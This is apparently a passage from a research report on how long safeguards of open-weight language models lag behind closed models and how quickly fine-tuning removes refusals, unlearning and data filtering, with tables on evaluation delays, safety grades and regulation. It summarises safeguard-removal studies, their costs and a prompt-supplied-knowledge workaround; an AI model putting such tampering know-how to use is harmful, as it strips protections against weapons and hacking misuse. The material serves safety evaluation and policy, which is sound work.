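| Reasoning through a written moderation policy | July 2025 (OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent) | October 2025 (gpt-oss-safeguard) | About 3 months |
| Detecting hacking misuse from activations | By January 2026 (Google, Gemini) | November 2026 (Reflection, Beam) | About 10 months |
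| Blocking help with chemical and biological weapons under sustained attack | May 2025 (Anthropic, Claude Opus 4) | None shown by December 2026 | More than 18 months, unless an untested guard qualifies |

The three-month figure assumes that Safety Reasoner was part of ChatGPT Agent from its launch. OpenAI first developed the tool for internal use, so the true lag may be longer. The lag also depends on the test, since the open version had caught up on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set but not on its internal one. It doesn't measure how long other developers needed to catch up, because OpenAI made both guards and chose when to publish the open one.

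The ten-month lag is a better guide to how long catching up takes, because a different company, Reflection, built the open version after Google and Anthropic had described their methods. Reflection's probe counts as an open match only if operators can obtain it along with Beam's weights. It also works only with Beam, so a company that hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to train its own. Reflection used more than a million labelled passages to train the probe for Beam.

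The third lag is a censored observation, and it is weak because nobody has tested the open guards against the kind of attack that Anthropic's classifiers faced. One of them might already be good enough.

### Who a downloadable guard protects

Mistral offers Shieldstral only for people to run themselves, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. A short lag benefits operators who need such a tool, such as a school that hosts an open-weight model. The school could use Shieldstral to screen pupils' messages on one inexpensive processor, without building its own filter or sending the messages to an outside service.

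A downloadable guard can't stop an operator who wants harmful answers, because the operator can run the model without it. Even if the lag for guard classifiers fell to zero, the period without protection against deliberate misuse would therefore be no shorter.

Developers can also use a classifier to screen a model's training data before release. Mistral built Shieldstral partly to screen its fine-tuning data, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. Someone who downloads the model can't switch that screening off, although they can try to train the removed material back in.

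## How long safeguards built into the weights survive

Anyone who downloads a model can keep training it, so a safeguard in the weights lasts only until someone trains it away. In experiments so far, refusals and attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model have rarely survived more than a few hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works much better. But at the model sizes researchers have tested, undoing even that costs less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable data.

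### Refusals, unlearning and rehearsed attacks

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around intact abilities. A little more training can therefore bring those abilities back.

Researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals with few resources. *TamperBench* reports that all 21 models in its main experiment, which had up to 8 billion parameters, lost their safeguards to at least one attack. Five of these models had extra defences meant to make their safeguards harder to break. The testers tried 40 settings of each attack on each model, and counted only altered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge. They graded each version from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly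 it helped with harmful requests. The most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. RMU, a common method, pushes the model's internal activity on a dangerous topic towards random values while keeping its activity on other topics unchanged. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested it with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After RMU, their model was very bad at predicting medical text, but it improved almost as soon as they began retraining it, which suggests most of the knowledge was still there.

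Some unlearning doesn't survive further training on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal activity that harmful examples set off. Training on general encyclopaedia text quickly made it ineffective, so an attacker would not have needed any dangerous data.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand its authors' rigorous testing. TAR was later one of the five defences that failed in *TamperBench*. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

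A likely reason is that rehearsal prepares a model only for the attacks its designers thought of. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of tampering. According to *TamperBench*, researchers often report that their own defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

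If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch rather than uncover it. To test how much harder that is, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only how they filtered the text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version used a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the keyword list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

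Researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they used versions whose answers are harder to guess. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

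The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 24,453 documents about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking. But four such attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that much training as enough to reverse the safeguard and estimate that one run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand extra steps, if needed, would cost an attacker very little.

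Data may be the larger expense. The attack used a ready-made set of documents from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material on truly dangerous topics could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. If so, a filtered model's protection depends mostly on how hard that material is to collect.

An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

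This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. Casper and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether a large model that knows nothing about a subject can use search results as well as one that knows it thoroughly. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using such sources, and the same may be true of models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, and that a tendency such as toxic language doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because attackers and defenders learn from the same material, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

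### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless article can contain a few sensitive sentences. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Compared with RMU, token filtering withstood 13 times as much retraining and document filtering 1.5 times as much.

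*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps dangerous material in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into separate modules, which a developer can disable. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering out the material and resisted retraining better than unlearning. A developer could use one training run to produce a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone to download.

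Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are their results for models with about a billion parameters:

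| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack 20 times longer, but it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Retraining on that many tokens would take about 40 seconds on one Nvidia H100 at the processing speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Some of the protection lasted longer, and on medical exam questions the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one after about eight times as much retraining.

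Document filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens in this experiment and about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, a 3,000-fold difference. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and attack data, and one measured text prediction while the other measured correct answers. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands therefore means little without a description of the test. A safeguard can also appear resistant merely because the model's weights are hard to train, as the re-examination of earlier filtering experiments found.

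Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the original training data, then trained the finished models on those proteins. For a model with 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability cost $47 to $79. The protein data was public, so collecting it was not an obstacle.

The cost of undoing the filter rose three- to sixfold between the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If it kept rising in proportion to size, it would reach up to about $8,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters. This is a rough extrapolation from one training run at each size, but it suggests that size alone won't make undoing the filter too expensive for an organised group.

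Larger models may not be harder to retrain, relative to the amount of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that the retraining needed to undo a filter, as a share of the original training, shrank as models got bigger, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

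### Filtering at frontier scale

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well strict filtering resists tampering in a frontier-sized language model. *Deep Ignorance* used the largest language models in these filtering experiments, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as they do.

The closest evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology text from the model's training data and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had its biology data halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss-120b was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference.

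This cut was much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is better evidence against weak filtering than against filtering large models. Rathi and Radford found that strict filtering removed more ability as models grew, as did Maiwald and colleagues, which is some reason to expect it to work at larger sizes. More recently, Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the company's test scores measure the model as released, not how quickly further training would restore the lost skill.

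### How OpenAI tested the worst case before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI also prepared for gpt-oss-120b's refusals to fail. Before the model's release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

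They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to web browsing, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the biology version also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

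| | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Four outside biology tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking | No better on any test, and behind on most | Not compared |

The nonprofit SecureBio helped run the outside biology tests. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

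The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High". For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b fell short of High in both biology and hacking. The comparison with other open-weight models helped assess how much the release would add to what people could already download. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss performed at or near the level of an existing open-weight model on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

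A refusal test measures whether the published model will help, while a worst-case study estimates how much help someone could get after changing it. One of the biology tests, which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows the difference. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, so a refusal test would have given it a perfect score. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A worst-case study also gives a developer grounds for release that don't depend on the refusals lasting, much like the tests Thinking Machines ran on Inkling.

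Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so their comparison exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try to teach the model the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. A determined attacker might therefore get further than they did, especially as methods improve.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each release is compared only with existing models, a series of open-weight models could reach a dangerous level even if each one were only slightly more capable than the last. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well.

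### Safeguard lifetime

A safeguard's lifetime is how long it lasts against a given attacker after the weights are released. Laboratory experiments usually measure it in training steps, tokens or dollars. To compare it with the capability lag, we need to measure it in calendar time, including the time spent finding hardware, collecting data and training. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. So refusals might last a few hours against a skilled team, while a strict data filter might last for months if the material it removed is hard to find.

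Lifetime can be added to the four dates used to measure the safeguard lag. Suppose a closed model reaches capability level *c* with safeguard *s* in January 2025. Open-weight model A reaches *c* in July 2025 with an equally strong safeguard, but someone removes it after 3 days. Model B follows in January 2026, and its safeguard lasts 60 days. The safeguard lag then depends on how long the protection has to last to count:

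| Minimum lifetime | First open-weight model to qualify | Safeguard lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model A | 6 months |
| 30 days | Model B | 12 months |
| 1 year | None by December 2026 | More than 23 months |

If a safeguard doesn't have to last a minimum time to count, open-weight developers appear to have caught up in six months, even though their safeguard worked for only three days. A sensible minimum would be the time defenders need to prepare.

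For someone planning harm, the important date is when the first unprotected version becomes available. If open-weight model *i* comes out on date $T_i$ and its safeguard lasts for a time $\ell_i$, that date is

$$T_{unprotected}(c) = \min_i\,(T_i + \ell_i)$$

The formula takes the earliest date because an attacker needs only one suitable model. In the example, that date is three days after model A's release. Model B's stronger safeguard does little to limit access to *c*, because people can still use the altered copy of model A.

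The safeguard on model A therefore gave defenders only three days beyond the six-month capability lag. If it had lasted six months, they would have had a year in total. Making a safeguard last longer gives defenders as much extra time as delaying the release of the weights by the same period, and legitimate users can use the model in the meantime. But it helps only if no other equally capable open-weight model loses its protection sooner.

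Safeguards on closed models fail too, but the developer can repair them for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The share of time that a safeguard works is therefore a better measure for closed models.

Accounting for how long safeguards last doesn't change when the unprotected period for agentic hacking starts, because GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop testers in the first place, so their lifetime was effectively zero. Safeguard lifetimes could matter more in biology, where developers have put more effort into protection.

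### Damaged models and users who never try

Removing a safeguard can also damage the model, which is one objection to these experiments. When *TamperBench* dropped its limit on how much ability a model could lose, some attacks produced models that agreed to harmful requests but were probably too weak to be much help. An unskilled attacker could easily end up with such a model.

Skilled attackers can mostly avoid damaging a model's other abilities. *TamperBench* found an effective attack within the 10% limit for every model, and gpt-oss kept its general abilities after it stopped refusing. In the protein experiments, retraining made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones. Damage to more demanding skills could be larger. *TamperBench* measured ability with 560 general-knowledge questions, and a model might do well on those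 but lose track during a long task.

Many users very likely never try to remove a safeguard, and for them a refusal works as well a year after release as on the first day. Nobody appears to have counted how many people do try. The number matters less than it might seem because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one team can share its altered copy with everyone else. For casual users, a safeguard therefore lasts until such a copy is easy to find and run, which could take a long time for the largest models.

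Fine-tuning for ordinary work can also weaken refusals by accident, and protection from data filtering is clearly more resistant to this. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text disabled circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' protection. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes can therefore expect to keep the filter's protection.

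## When evaluations and safety documents appear

Because nobody can patch downloaded weights, a safety test is most useful before release. For leading open-weight models, outsiders usually publish their first results about a month after the weights come out. Leading closed developers mostly arrange outside testing before launch. These dates are easy to collect, even for models whose safeguards nobody has tried to break. But they are a weak measure of protection, because a model that has been tested may still have poor safeguards.

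### From release to the first outside results

The delay in this table runs from the day the weights became public, or the launch day for closed models, to the day outside results on hacking, biology, safeguards or misaligned behaviour appeared:

| Model | Release | Developer's own safety tests | First outside results | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | No system card | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 253 |
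| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Worst-case study, same day | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Not recorded | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | None at release | Outside researchers, later | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | None mentioned | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | None on hacking or safeguards | CAISI and AISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 |
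| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | Not recorded | AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | −4 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | Two hacking benchmarks | Anthropic, 29 September 2026 | About 32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Exploit test | AISI, early December 2026 | 27 to 31 |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | System card | Nine organisations, in the system card | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | System card | AISI and Apollo Research, on misalignment | 0 |
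| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | System card | Four organisations, in the system card | 0 |

The median open-weight delay is about a month, regardless of the exact figure for Kimi K2.5. Each delay is an upper limit, because a university group or small company may have published something sooner. SecureBio had also helped test gpt-oss before its release.

The long wait for an evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence about DeepSeek itself. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the tests as a response to the AI Action Plan, in which the US government told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. That plan dates from July 2025, six months after R1's release. The drop from 253 days to about 30 therefore mostly reflects a new testing programme, and developers may not have changed their habits.

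Evaluations can also be published some time after they are completed. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights were released, and published it nine days later. Until then the public had only Z.ai's own figures, and CAISI found that these included no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards.

Even when developers publish figures, those figures can mislead. DeepSeek's benchmark results put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026), using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results, put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

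Safeguard tests often come later than capability tests. CAISI's May report on V4-Pro covered only capability and cost. HELM had refusal scores for the model by the end of May, but the first government comment on its refusals came in AISI's July study, at least 78 days after release. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured capability and political censorship, but not whether the model would help with misuse. AISI's December study of Kimi K3.1 Pro compared the models' capabilities. If the delay were counted only to the first government safeguard test, it would be longer than a month, and some of these models may still not have had such a test.

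The table also leaves out models that no outsider chose to examine. CAISI concentrates on Chinese models, and gpt-oss has a date only because CAISI used it as a comparison for DeepSeek's models. Kimi K2 Thinking was tested even though it wasn't widely used. A month after release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. The typical open-weight model probably goes untested for much longer than a month, and many may never get a government test. Automated benchmarks cover more models, with 56 in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, but they test each one less thoroughly.

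### What happens before a closed launch

The zeros for closed models also need some qualification. Nine organisations, including CAISI, AISI and Microsoft, tested GPT-5 before launch, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. They looked at biological weapons, hacking, jailbreaks and autonomous behaviour. The longest unbroken access lasted two to three weeks, and OpenAI gave at least one tester a version without refusal training. But OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely before the tests finished. OpenAI also had the final say over what its system card included, though METR published its own full report.

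Outside testers checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception and self-preservation, so its figure of zero doesn't cover misuse testing. Google paid outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't name them, and its own staff wrote the reports. Closed developers produce results sooner partly because they control who tests the model and what the public reads about it.

Open-weight developers sometimes test their models without publishing the results. Z.ai told the institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to China's industry ministry, had evaluated GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues". Z.ai reported giving outside testers a version without refusal training, setting no limit on queries, and letting them publish after release without its approval. As described, those terms are at least as good as OpenAI's, but outsiders can't judge how thorough the testing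 was without published results. The institute found no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### Staged release

A developer can give testers a head start by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on the seventh day of that eleven-day period, before the weights were due, so K3 is the only open-weight model in the table with a negative delay. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights and a technical report followed.

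Testing a hosted model limits what evaluators can measure. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Testers who can only send prompts also can't fine-tune the weights, so they can't measure what an attacker could do after downloading them. A developer could solve this by giving trusted testers the weights early.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, because of its hacking skills, gave selected security partners two weeks with it before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models most capable of hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, but outsiders can't learn from these what the partners found or what Z.ai changed as a result. Any improvements were not enough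 to stop Anthropic's researchers, who got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques a month later.

The two weeks may have done more to help defenders than to improve the safeguards. Axios reports that Z.ai launched a programme to scan open-source projects for bugs, and that the company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Still, two weeks is short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking, and many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix.

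Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently while it was still withholding those of GLM-5.3. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. If Flash shares much of the larger model's hacking skill, the hold achieved less than it seemed to. Z.ai's published hacking scores are for the larger model, so they don't show whether it does.

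### How much a published test proves

Even thorough testing may not establish whether a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. For example, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

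A model's safety documentation also doesn't always reflect how strong its safeguards are. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly every hazardous virology question, even though Google published detailed tests of its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. GLM-5.2 came with no safeguard results but refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

A document is more informative if it specifies the attacker the testers had in mind. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave this vague. He proposes that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise one company may test against a novice with an afternoon and another against a funded team with a year, and both will report that they tested for misuse. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss specified much of this.

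Publishing before release still gives outsiders something to check and records what a developer knew when it decided to release the model. The gpt-oss and Inkling releases show that open-weight developers can do this. The Chinese models in the table matter more for the safeguard lag because several were the most capable open-weight models of their time, and none of them is known to have come with a comparable study.

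### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's index is the broadest regular record of which companies publish safety information. Independent experts read the evidence and give each company a grade in six areas. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December and used 35 indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July with 37. Risk assessment is the area closest to the delays above:

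| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December | Risk assessment, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | D | F |
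| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

OpenAI's July grade is a C in the institute's scorecard but a C+ in its text.

The six indicators in the risk assessment grade cover tests for dangerous capabilities, the methods used to draw them out, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. The other 31 indicators include benchmark scores, safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, military work and positions on regulation. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how well a company's models resist misuse.

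The average score of the closed developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) fell from 2.06 in December to 1.90 in July, while that of the open-weight developers (Z.ai and DeepSeek) fell from 1.07 to 0.68. The gap grew from about 1.0 to 1.2 points, which is too small a change to mean much. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel of reviewers changed. Reviewers also weight the indicators as they see fit. They may have marked more strictly in July, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment.

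Some of the low grades reflect open weights or a lack of disclosure. Companies get credit on one indicator for preventing fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, which a company can hardly do once it publishes its weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer the July survey, and the institute acknowledges that it struggles to separate poor disclosure from poor practice. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before GLM-5.2 and that summer's staged releases.

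By then, five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. The four without one were DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, all of which publish open weights. The reviewers also criticised four of the five companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits.

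### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It adapts a general framework that Concordia wrote earlier with Shanghai AI Lab, and that one relies partly on controls that a developer loses once it publishes the weights.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. Red lines are outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Both cover areas such as hacking, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. To judge whether a release crosses a line, developers consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses a line when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand.

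Tse and colleagues set the trigger lower for open weights because more people can access the model and nobody can revoke their access. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it. In a hypothetical example, a closed model may score up to 70 on a test of dangerous biology because filters and account checks will reduce some of the risk. An open-weight developer might set the limit at 60 and apply it to a fine-tuned version. A model that scores 55 as published and 65 after fine-tuning would fail, although it would have passed as a closed model.

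The framework contains no such numbers, only a call for overall judgement. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. That flexibility is understandable when the science is unsettled, but with it an outsider will find it hard to show that a developer broke the rules.

Before release, the framework asks developers to:

- attack their own model by fine-tuning it and editing its weights
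- give auditors full access to the weights and internal states
- check whether safeguards survive other changes, such as compressing the model or merging it with another
- compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere
- repeat the affected tests after any major change to the training, tools or form of release

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the closed frontier. A model ahead of the frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, a model level with it needs standard tests, and a model well behind it needs only a simplified evaluation. When closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model with dangerous skills might qualify for lighter testing even though its own skills hadn't changed. The red lines should catch such a model, but only if the lighter tests are good enough to reveal those skills.

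The results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish the weights of a green model in full. A yellow model calls for staged or restricted release, and a red model should stay unpublished until it passes a new evaluation. If a model turns out to be red after release, the framework's only remaining measures are those taken by others, such as hosting sites.

Tse and colleagues wrote the framework as nonbinding recommendations, and it contains no promise that Z.ai will apply them to its next model. Company safety frameworks usually make stronger written commitments. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which a model that crosses a threshold triggers safeguards chosen in advance, though he adds that their real-world effect is largely untested. The new framework does suggest that Z.ai takes tampering seriously, and outsiders can compare the company's next release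 with its recommendations.

### Which rules require these documents

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests before release. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get enough time and computing power, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

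An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU rules, according to Tse and colleagues. Someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or risk can also become its provider under those rules. In principle this could include someone who removes the safeguards, but the rules would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader. Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta to sign.

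California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, before or when they deploy a new model. As of June 2026, these state laws were either in force or due to take effect. A developer that complied would have a delay of zero for its own tests, though not for independent ones. It is less clear how a state would enforce these laws against a foreign company that only posts weights on a sharing site.

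The US federal government chose a voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this review as a basis for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could leave gaps by declining to take part.

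The White House review of frontier AI models appears to exempt open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering open-weight models from US companies. Outsiders cannot check the exact terms because the White House finalised the review framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers as still unclear.

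Even a review that included open weights might add nothing to the public record, because the hacking test is classified. The review could still lead a developer to fix a problem or delay a release, but a table of publication dates would not show that benefit.

China's binding rules require companies to assess the security of generative AI services before launch, and regulators can fine them or suspend the service. But as of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or national standard that explicitly addressed frontier risks or set out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangers of large models, but the detailed tests it requires concern hacking.

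China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, deals with open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. The framework is guidance without penalties, though Chinese companies often adapt to such guidance before it becomes law.

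## How the gap changes estimates of cumulative risk

The harm from a lag depends on its length and on how likely serious misuse is in each month that people can download a capable model without lasting safeguards. Nobody knows this rate well, but combining it with the lag takes only simple arithmetic. The total risk usually depends less on a few months' difference in the lag than on how long the safeguards last or whether defenders use the delay to prepare.

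### From a yearly rate to a total probability

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval Δt, the chance of avoiding the event is about 1 − h(t)Δt. The chance of avoiding it for several years is the product of the chances for all the short intervals. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on predicting falls, shows that this product approaches e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, called the cumulative hazard. The probability that the event has happened by time T is therefore

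$$P = 1 - e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

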